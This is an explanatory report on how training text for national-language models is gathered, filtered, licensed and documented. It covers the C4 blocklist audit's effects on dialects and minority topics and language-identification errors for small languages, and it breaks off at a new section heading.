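# Training text for national-language models: sources, filtering, consent and what open projects disclose

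## How training text is gathered, cleaned and documented

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers call that text the training corpus and measure its size in tokens. A national-language model is one built mainly for the language or languages of one country or region. Governments, national libraries, universities and volunteer groups have all built such models, and many of them publish some account of where the text came from.

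The big commercial models already handle dozens of languages, so one reason to build another is to have control over it. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a paper on Thai models, describes a "sovereign setting" in which developers must control and understand a model's weights (the numbers it learns), data and training methods, while fitting the model to regional needs such as local legal reasoning.

These projects usually run short of text. Recent training runs use trillions of tokens, according to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages. The corpus was built from nearly 100 releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. About 40% of the documents in those releases were classified as English, and all other languages shared the rest. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's share. Arabic is the sixth most-spoken language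 in the world, yet *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) puts it at about 0.6% of pages in the first two Common Crawl releases of 2025. Even when a language has plenty of text, it can be hard for a country to find text in its own variety. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, reports that multilingual collections blur regional variants, so a developer in Portugal still has to separate European text from Brazilian.

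One way around the shortage is to start from a base model that someone else has already put through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. *BYOL* (2026) calls training from scratch infeasible for low-resource languages. It instead continues pretraining an existing model on text in the new language, then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of chosen examples. Other developers use translated text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes experiments with text machine-translated from English into Indonesian and Tamil. Both methods lose some provenance, the record of where a text came from, who made it, on what terms the developer obtained it and how it changed afterwards. A national project can document every page it adds and still know very little about the text used to train its base model.

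### One page, from crawl to corpus

In an invented example, a village newspaper in Friesland, in the north of the Netherlands, publishes a story online about a local baker who is closing her shop after a stroke. The story is in West Frisian, a minority language closely related to Dutch. It includes the baker's name and age, with the reporter's e-mail address at the bottom.

**Crawling.** Few developers collect web pages themselves. Most start from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It releases a new crawl about once a month, and the one for July 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages. Its crawler, CCBot, gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web, so sites that few others link to, such as a village newspaper's, get lower priority.

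Before CCBot collects anything, it checks the site for a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists what crawlers may not collect. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets the standard for this file. Each group of lines starts with a crawler's name, or an asterisk for all crawlers, and then allows or disallows particular paths. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies. If the newspaper has no such file, crawlers may take the whole site. The rules are only requests and, under the standard, "not a form of access authorization". CCBot follows them, but the file can't stop a crawler that ignores them.

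**Text extraction.** Common Crawl stores each page as raw code, including its menus and cookie notices. It also supplies a plain-text version. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, reports that this version contained leftover menu text, so the team ran its own extraction program on the raw records, as Penedo and colleagues also did.

**Language identification.** A small model called a classifier compares short sequences of letters in each text with those typical of the languages it covers, then returns the most likely language and a confidence score. If it has no label for West Frisian, a West Frisian text is either discarded or labelled as another language, most likely Dutch. Developers then discard documents whose scores fall below a cut-off. Some older corpora used the same cut-off for every language, 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in another. Penedo and colleagues set a separate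 cut-off for each language, one standard deviation below its median score but never under 0.3 or over 0.9.

Developers remove the many duplicates in web text because, as *Fine PT-PT Web* notes, doing so produces better models and reduces memorisation, in which a model reproduces training text word for word. In the English corpus behind *Olmo 3* (2025), this step alone cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

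Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies the standard method is MinHash, and both the Turkish team and Penedo and colleagues run it with the same settings. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and boils these down to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as a match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of five-word runs that the two documents share, divided by the number of different runs in both together. Any one of the 112 numbers then agrees with probability *s*, and the chance of a match is

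1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is about 92% when *s* is 0.8 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. So the method catches a reprint with a new headline and mostly leaves alone two reporters' accounts of the same event.

Deduplication keeps one copy from each cluster, which may not be the original. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy. If a regional news portal has reprinted the baker's story, the corpus may hold the portal's copy under the portal's address, and the village newspaper's robots.txt file does not apply to that copy.

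**Quality and toxicity filtering.** Developers first apply simple rules, which may drop pages where words repeat too often, the average word is unusually long or short, or few lines end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues also require at least two very common words of the language, which removes gibberish and mislabelled pages. A learned filter may follow. The Hindi pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), for example, uses a large language model to grade documents for educational quality and toxicity. A blocklist needs less computation and discards any page that contains a listed word. All these filters remove good text along with the bad, and they exclude some kinds of writer more than others. The choice of what to score also matters, because a short item about a bakery might well score badly on educational quality even if it is written in good Frisian.

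**Removal of personal data.** *MoganBert-TR* includes a step that masks personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. E-mail addresses and most phone numbers are easy to find because they have a recognisable format. Names are harder to find because they have no such format, and deleting them all would ruin most news stories. In the example, masking would probably remove the reporter's e-mail address but leave the baker's name, her village and the mention of her stroke.

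The order of the steps varies. The Turkish team removed duplicates last, which takes less computation because less text is left by then. Penedo and colleagues removed them before filtering, so that they could test one filter after another without duplicates distorting the comparison.

### Whose consent

Three parties could claim a say over the baker's story. The first is the rightsholder, probably the newspaper's publisher, though a freelance reporter may have kept the copyright. The second is the baker, who owns no part of the article. It does contain her personal data, including health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects more strictly than most personal data. Speakers of West Frisian are the third, because they will be affected by what a Frisian model produces.

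If the publisher signs a contract that lets a developer train on the paper's whole archive, that settles the copyright but nothing for the baker, who spoke to a reporter for a local readership and never gave the publisher power to agree to other uses on her behalf. Even if the baker is delighted to be in the corpus, the developer still needs the publisher's permission or a legal exception that makes permission unnecessary. An endorsement from a Frisian language council would not license the article or waive the baker's privacy.

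Some developers already treat licensing and personal privacy as separate matters. *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, by the Dutch team of van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), includes sentences made from Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may reuse without conditions, but leaves out entries on people who have no Wikipedia page, for privacy reasons.

The community's claim is the hardest to define. Copyright protects particular texts but gives speakers no right over their language, and it is unclear who would represent them. A Frisian novelist who wants her books in the corpus could fairly resent a council's veto. But a small language may have so little text online that one corpus includes most of it, and its speakers will be the ones reading the model's mistakes in translated leaflets and school material. People disagree about whether this gives the community a right of consent or is only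 a good reason to consult it, and the answer probably depends on how the community has been treated before.

### Opt-in, opt-out and licences

Under an opt-in arrangement, a developer may use a text only after its owner agrees, while under an opt-out arrangement the developer may use it unless the owner objects. The difference is largest for owners who do nothing. If the publisher of a village newspaper has never thought about crawlers, for example, a developer may use the newspaper's text only under an opt-out arrangement.

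Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving that use. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends (reproduced in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

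Lawmakers adopted that wording before the present boom in language models, and people have since argued about whether it covers training them. By December 2025, EU courts had consistently treated AI training as a form of mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, agreed that the exception generally allows training. But he considered the question hypothetical in the case before him, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, and warned that his views on such points were sometimes provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were only starting their deliberations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Whether or not the exception covers training, it concerns copyright and related rights, so it does not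 give a developer the baker's permission.

The law is less settled on how an owner must opt out. For online content, the directive mentions "machine-readable means" without saying which. heise online's *AI Training* reports that in December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg, in a photographer's case about an image dataset, held that an opt-out in plain language was not enough and that owners cannot opt out at all from mining for scientific research. The second point matters here because universities build many of the national-language models. The case has gone on to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that two months before the Hamburg ruling, a Danish court accepted that a ban in a website's ordinary policy page could be enough.

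Part of the problem is the phrase itself. In *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), a Common Crawl engineer gives the example of a crawler that can open a file of legal terms but can't work out from it whether it may take the page. Publishers also have too many signals to choose from. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen techniques, and its page on their adoption, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, notes that the signals do not always agree. Van Oort and colleagues conclude that no available crawling tool finds every valid opt-out with an acceptable error rate, so obeying robots.txt may not be enough. A newspaper that blocks CCBot today also keeps its pages out of later crawls only, and the copies in earlier crawls remain.

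Licences avoid some of this, because the owner has stated the terms in advance. A permissive licence allows reuse, including commercial reuse, with few conditions. CC-BY, for instance, requires little more than credit to the author. A share-alike licence, such as Wikipedia's, requires anyone who adapts the work to publish the result under the same licence. Nobody knows for certain whether a model counts as an adaptation of the text it learned from. If it does, a developer who trains on Wikipedia may have to release the model on Wikipedia's terms, so cautious developers leave such text out.

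### What an outsider can check

Two kinds of document, both first proposed in 2018, are now commonly used to describe datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It answers a fixed set of questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, what it is fit for and who maintains it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which is specific to language data. It records which variety of a language the texts represent, who wrote or spoke them and in what situation. A good data statement for a Norwegian corpus would distinguish between the country's two written standards. If the text comes from the open web, an accurate statement will have gaps, because nobody knows who wrote most of it.

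Both are still descriptions, and a reader has to take them on trust unless the developer publishes more. The possibilities can be roughly ordered from least disclosure to most.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A description | Whether the account is complete and consistent with itself | A reader learns that the corpus contains "Frisian news" |
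| A list of sources | Whether a site or collection is on the list, and what its licence or robots.txt file allowed | The publisher finds the newspaper's address, but not which articles survived |
| The filtering code | Which rules the developer applied, and what they do to a sample page | Anyone can run the story through the filters and see whether it passes |
| A search tool | Whether a given name or sentence is in the corpus | The baker looks herself up |
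| The full text | Nearly everything about the contents: languages, errors, leftover personal data | Anyone can read about her stroke |

The EU now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This summary belongs near the bottom of this ladder; the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents it as a "common minimal baseline".

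A higher rung does not always include the ones below it. Code is of limited use without the classifiers and word lists it calls on. A search may find nothing only because the text uses a different spelling. Even the full text of a finished corpus doesn't show what the filters removed. To see that, an outsider also needs the text from before filtering, which Penedo and colleagues did release. None of the five rungs proves that the model was trained on the published corpus. For that, an outsider would need records of the training run or enough computing power to repeat it.

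Publishing a training corpus in full can also conflict with consent. A newspaper may agree to training but refuse to let anyone download its archive, in which case the contract rules out full publication. People whose medical histories are in the corpus have more to lose if it is open than if it is closed, since every download creates another copy that cannot be recalled. Offering a search tool, or giving access only to researchers who sign an agreement, exposes less, but researcher-only access prevents people from checking for themselves whether they are in the corpus.

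## What a list of banned words removed from an English web corpus

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made to train a language model called T5. They ran the April 2019 release of Common Crawl through a series of filters, one of which discarded any page containing a word on a blocklist.

C4 became one of the most widely used open corpora, and it was the first for which outsiders measured in detail what a filter had removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the banned-word list removed a lot of pornography, but also 42% of the pages in African American English.

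### How the list worked

The list is called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its makers wanted to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. A crude list does little harm there, because at worst the user has to finish typing a word, but it matters more when the list is used to select a model's training text. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, among them one that Black speakers have reclaimed. The filter ignored context and frequency, so it removed a long article on sexual health that used a listed word once, just as it removed a page of pornography.

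A rule like this hits long pages hardest. Suppose that a listed word turns up once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose. The chance that a page of *n* words contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This is about 4% for a page of 400 words and 33% for one of 4,000.

To find out what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues needed the corpus from just before that step. Google had released the code for C4, but running it cost thousands of dollars. The researchers produced and published three versions of the corpus. The first is filtered only by language and has 1.1 billion pages. The second applies every filter except the blocklist and has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. The third is C4 itself, with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist alone removed the pages that are in the second version but not the third.

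The list removed under 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

### What was on the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, so most of what the list removed was not the sexual material that its best-known words suggest. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, though some consisted of hate speech.

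The team then searched for 22 patterns of words that name people by gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The value for a word is zero if the list removes pages containing it at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for any racial or ethnic group.

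Some of those pages were pornography, so the researchers read a sample of 50. They judged 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian", and 36% of those that mentioned "gay", to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, the true figures could be a dozen percentage points higher or lower. On these numbers, the list was right more often than wrong by its designers' own standard. But a developer who wants a model to connect the word "lesbian" with something other than pornography has good reason to remove the pornographic pages and keep the inoffensive ones, and a word list can't separate the two.

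### Whose English the list removed

Nobody can reliably tell from a web page who wrote it, and Dodge and colleagues thought it ethically questionable to try. They instead estimated each page's dialect, using a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had published in 2016. Blodgett's team had matched the locations of 60 million tweets to US census figures on race and ethnicity so that the model could learn which words were associated with each population. The model estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories, and Dodge's team assigned each page to the most likely one.

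| Dialect category | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A page in African American English was therefore nearly seven times as likely to disappear as one in White-aligned English.

There are two reasons to treat the 42% with some care. First, the dialect model was trained on tweets, and most web pages are longer and more formal. Second, the list and the dialect model may respond to the same words. If a reclaimed slur makes the model more likely to choose African American English, then some pages are in that category partly because they contain a listed word, which partly explains the high removal rate. Pages by the same writers without such words may have been classified as White-aligned and kept.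 The removed pages are still missing from the corpus, but 42% is the rate for pages the model recognised as African American English, which may differ from the rate for everything that Black Americans write.

### What happens to a small dialect's share

Suppose that a corpus has 100,000 pages and that 1,000 of them, or 1%, are in a minority dialect. A filter removes 42% of those and 6.2% of the rest. That leaves 580 pages in the dialect and 92,862 others, so the dialect's share is now

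580 / (580 + 92,862) ≈ 0.62%

The dialect has lost 38% of its share, though the filter removed less than 7% of the corpus. For any small dialect, the new share is roughly the old one multiplied by 0.58/0.938, or about 0.62. Developers usually run several filters in a row. A second filter with the same bias, acting independently of the first, would reduce the share to about 0.38%.

Applying the same shortcut in reverse to C4 suggests that if African American English is 0.07% of the finished corpus, it was about 0.11% before the blocklist. By this estimate, the list removed roughly 185,000 pages in the dialect, out of 30 million in all. That is a real loss, but the dialect was already very scarce before the list was applied. The web may contain little of it, or the dialect model may often miss it in formal prose. Earlier filters may also have removed some, since one required 99% confidence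 that a page was in English.

Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists altogether. They also predicted that models trained on a corpus filtered this way would perform poorly on text from and about minorities. This is plausible, but they trained no models to test it.

### The same list, five years on

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list again, alongside a list of slurs and two classifiers. They drew sentences from a newer Common Crawl release and examined the 72,659 that at least one of the four filters flagged. Of these, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

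These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't mean the C4 list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The C4 list accounts for more of the flags on some groups than on others. The slur list had the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the transgender mentions in the count and 5.7% of the cisgender ones.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. Two students are a small panel, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so an ordinary sample might give a different rate. All four filters also let through the same 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

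Developers have since tried other methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts their ways of removing harmful text into eight strategies. One alternative is to filter pages by their web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score based on the words in the address, weighted by severity. This method keeps a medical article on an ordinary site but removes every page on a blocked site.

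### Classifiers and the examples they learn from

A classifier weighs all the words in a text, so it should make fewer crude mistakes than a list. Its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it.

For toxicity, those examples are usually online comments that paid workers have labelled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with such data. Workers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity.

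Xu and colleagues tested the effects of making a finished model less toxic. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including further training on non-toxic comments and using a second model to steer its output. None of the methods filters the pretraining corpus, so the study bears on C4 only indirectly. For three of them, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

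All four methods reduced toxic output, but one of them multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent White-aligned tweets, and another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets also found that the treated models went off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English.

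OpenAI trained the quality classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 model, to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages, and the classifier gave higher scores to pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They chose school papers because census data describe the area around each school.

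Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high. A school in a wholly rural county scored about seven points below a similar school in a wholly urban one. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

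Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The scores had little to do with quality as people usually judge it. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

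In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to adults and to ten filters. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used these pages to work out each site's subject and location, whether a person or an organisation ran it and, for individuals, their occupation. They then ran another page from each site through the filters.

Subject again had the largest effect on which pages the filters removed. One set of simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were shops that listed products under photographs, so there was little text for the filter to assess. Dropping the tenth of all pages that scored lowest on a rebuilt GPT-3 classifier removed a third of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations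 scored slightly lower on the learned quality filters.

The simple rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and the other filters also favoured individuals. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors.

In both studies, quality filters sorted mostly by subject and genre, and the social bias was fairly weak. This problem is milder than the sevenfold gap in C4 but harder to notice, because few people object to a filter for "quality". The filters don't take writers' wishes into account, but Lucy and colleagues add that removal isn't always a harm, since some writers would rather keep their pages out of a training corpus.

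### What toxicity filtering gains and costs

The studies so far look at which texts a filter flags, or at models that someone altered after training. Measuring how corpus filtering affects a model requires training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, each.

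To test toxicity filters, they started from C4 without its blocklist and applied one filter at a time. One filter was the original word list, and the others used different cut-offs on Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text, and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table shows the average change relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

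| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Reverse filter, which drops the *least* toxic pages | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Every ordinary filter tested made the model produce less toxic text. The filters also made the model worse at recognising such text, though not by much until the strictest setting. At that setting, the score fell most on the hardest test, from 84.2 to 75.6. This test used hateful messages that people had written to fool a classifier. The drop would matter to a broadcaster that wanted a national-language model to moderate its comment pages.

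At a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output almost as much as the word list did, while removing a third less text. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, Perspective, because it also scored the models' output. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as abusive, a model that avoids the dialect will get a lower toxicity score, which would count as a success in this experiment.

Strict filtering also lowered question-answering scores, by 2.7% on average at the 0.3 cut-off. Longpre and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the models had less text to learn from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the total, from a deliberately small training corpus made the model significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences caused the same loss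 of capability but did not reduce bias as much, so the loss of capability came from having less text.

### The case for filtering

The people who could gain most from filtering are often those whose pages it removes. Longpre and colleagues tested models with prompts about gender, race and religion that other researchers had designed to draw out abuse. The model trained on unfiltered text gave a toxic continuation 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% after filtering with the word list and 1.2% with the strictest classifier. A gay teenager who uses a chatbot for homework may care more about this difference than about how many pages on same-sex marriage it was trained on.

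Abusive pages also tend to be about particular people. If a page gives a woman's address and calls for people to harass her, a model that can repeat it adds to the harm. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents in the Pile, a large English corpus from 22 sources, were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as others to contain names, addresses and similar details, though they found no such pattern in C4.

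Developers also have legal reasons to filter. European data protection law treats information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation as sensitive, like health data. German law restricts the distribution of material that incites hatred against ethnic or religious groups, with exceptions for research and teaching, and a developer who publishes a corpus distributes everything in it. A banned-word list is a weak way to meet these duties, because a page can reveal that someone is gay without using any listed word. Stranisci and colleagues also found that their four filters often missed private information.

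Developers still filter for these reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's pretraining corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering before training remains safer as long as the safeguards added afterwards are weak. It deals with dangerous knowledge rather than insults, but the same reasoning applies, because a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one that has only learned to withhold it.

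People also worry about this power to make a model ignorant, especially where a government pays for the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, points out that the same filters can suppress any information that someone in authority dislikes. It adds that whoever filters a public corpus also shapes the models that other developers train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. C4's blocklist affected other developers' models in this way, though nobody intended censorship. Every team that trained on the standard version used text filtered with a list that was first made for a search box and included the word "sex".

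### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They argue that a model must be trained on toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, and that a clear representation is easier to suppress afterwards.

Researchers trained a series of models with a billion parameters each, all on the same amount of clean text from C4. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, and steering worked best. To steer a model, a researcher finds the pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activity away from that pattern as the model writes. If the model was trained on little toxic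 text, the pattern overlaps with unrelated ones, so suppressing it does more damage.

The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in response to one set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
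| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering gave it the lowest toxicity score but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, more so than the clean model. Weak steering reduced prediction quality very little. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

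This is good evidence against the idea that the cleanest corpus always gives the safest model. It is less useful to a project that publishes its base model for anyone to download, as many national projects do, because nobody can make the people who download it apply the steering. Without steering, they get the worst model in the table. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accepts that some toxic text helps but holds that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

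Li and colleagues also do not solve the problem with C4. The blocklist wrongly removed pages about medicine, marriage and law, as well as pages in a dialect that the corpus barely contained, and 4chan posts cannot replace them. But if a corpus can safely contain more toxic text than developers thought, they can use looser filters, which would let more of those pages through.

### How much of this applies outside English

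Every removal rate and test score above comes from English text. The school newspapers and the dialect categories in the C4 audit are American. Dodge and colleagues warn that many of their analyses may not hold for other languages.

The arithmetic of shares applies in any language, and word lists tend to remove long pages in any language. The other findings have to be measured again for each one. An English blocklist that includes the insult "slut" would wrongly remove many Swedish pages, because the word means "end" in Swedish. In a language with many word endings, a list of dictionary forms would miss most uses of the words on it. Each wrongly removed page is also a greater loss where text is scarce, and language identification, which the next section covers, adds further errors.

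Developers working in other languages also accept losing harmless text in order to remove harmful text, and some say so. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking entire websites when too many of their pages contained banned expressions. The developers set the thresholds to catch as much harmful text as possible, and the paper acknowledges that this blocked many harmless sites.

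To repeat the C4 audit in another language, a team would need the unfiltered text and a way to identify language varieties that the filter might remove disproportionately, such as Surinamese Dutch or the Swedish of Finland. For American English, identifying varieties took 60 million tweets and detailed census data on race, and few other countries have both.

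## How automatic cleaning treats small languages

The research on C4 measured what filters removed from an English corpus. Small languages have an earlier problem, which is that much of the text automatic tools keep may not be in the right language.

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers from the language technology community, who between them knew about 70 languages well. The volunteers checked 205 corpora from five public multilingual datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text from Common Crawl, and the other three pair sentences with their translations. For each corpus, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each one as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for the paired datasets, wrongly translated.

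In 15 of the corpora, the sample contained no correct sentences. In 87, fewer than half the sentences were usable. The team deliberately included many of the smallest corpora, so these figures don't describe multilingual data in general. Some volunteers also judged languages they didn't speak, using dictionaries and web searches. But they were instructed to be forgiving, so the true quality may well be lower.

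In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when each language was weighted by its size, but only 72% when every language counted equally. The weighted average hid errors in smaller languages because 63% of the sentences are in the eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect.

Many errors were mix-ups between related languages. Much of mC4's Shona corpus was in Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, which the identifier had no label for. Others were harder to explain, such as a Hawaiian corpus that was largely in Twi, a language of Ghana. North Frisian, a relative of the West Frisian in the baker's story, was among the European languages with the lowest-quality text. In a sixth dataset, taken from a religious website, 48 of the 417 language codes were for sign languages, but the text under those codes was mostly English or Spanish, probably because the pages had contained videos with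 sign language interpretation.

Kreutzer and colleagues warn of "representation washing", in which a dataset's long list of languages gives a false impression of progress. People who don't speak a language can still do a basic check of its data. When volunteers judged whether sentences in one dataset were correct in languages they didn't speak, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time.

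### Why an accurate identifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose one web page in 100,000 is in a particular language. A language identifier finds 99% of those pages but also gives the same label to 0.1% of all other pages. In a crawl of 100 million pages, it would find 990 of the 1,000 pages in the language and mislabel about 100,000 others. Only about 1% of the pages with that label would be in the language.

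Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. Let *x* be the share of all text that is in the language, *r* the share of that text that the identifier finds, and *f* the share of other text that it mislabels. The precision, or the share of labelled text that is correct, is

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

The table applies this to the same identifier, with *r* at 99% and *f* at 0.1%.

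| Pages in the language | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Developers often test language identifiers on similar amounts of text in every language, which hides the problem. To reach 90% precision for the language in the last row, the identifier could mislabel only about one in 900,000 pages in other languages as that language.

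Caswell and colleagues at Google built language identifiers with median scores above 96% on test sets. They then ran one that covered 224 languages on about 100 billion web documents and asked people to check samples of the results in 17 languages. In the median language, only about 5% of the sentences had been identified correctly.

The mistakes were systematic. Half of the Oromo corpus was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because letter sequences such as "essa" are very common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Most of the Chechen corpus was Russian with a space after every letter. The corpus for Varhadi, an Indian language, was full of garbled PDFs. The web is so large that even a rare kind of junk can outnumber all the real text in a small language.

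The team tried three remedies. The first kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words were on a list of known words in the language. This removes gibberish but can't separate languages that share most of their vocabulary, such as Nigerian Pidgin and English. The second kept any sentence with at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin and doesn't occur in English. The third was a larger neural network, trained partly on the noisy crawl. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language after each remedy.

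| Language | No filter | Known words | Distinctive word | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2.1 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 94.6 |
| Oromo | 5.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 33.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 |
| Swiss German | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Median of all languages checked | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

The best method depended on the language, and someone had to read the results to identify it. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is close to Portuguese, none of the methods worked. Stricter language identification also removes good text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a similar network to a Lingala corpus, the share of correct sentences rose from 8% to 80%, but half of the correct sentences were lost.

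### Adjusting each step to the language

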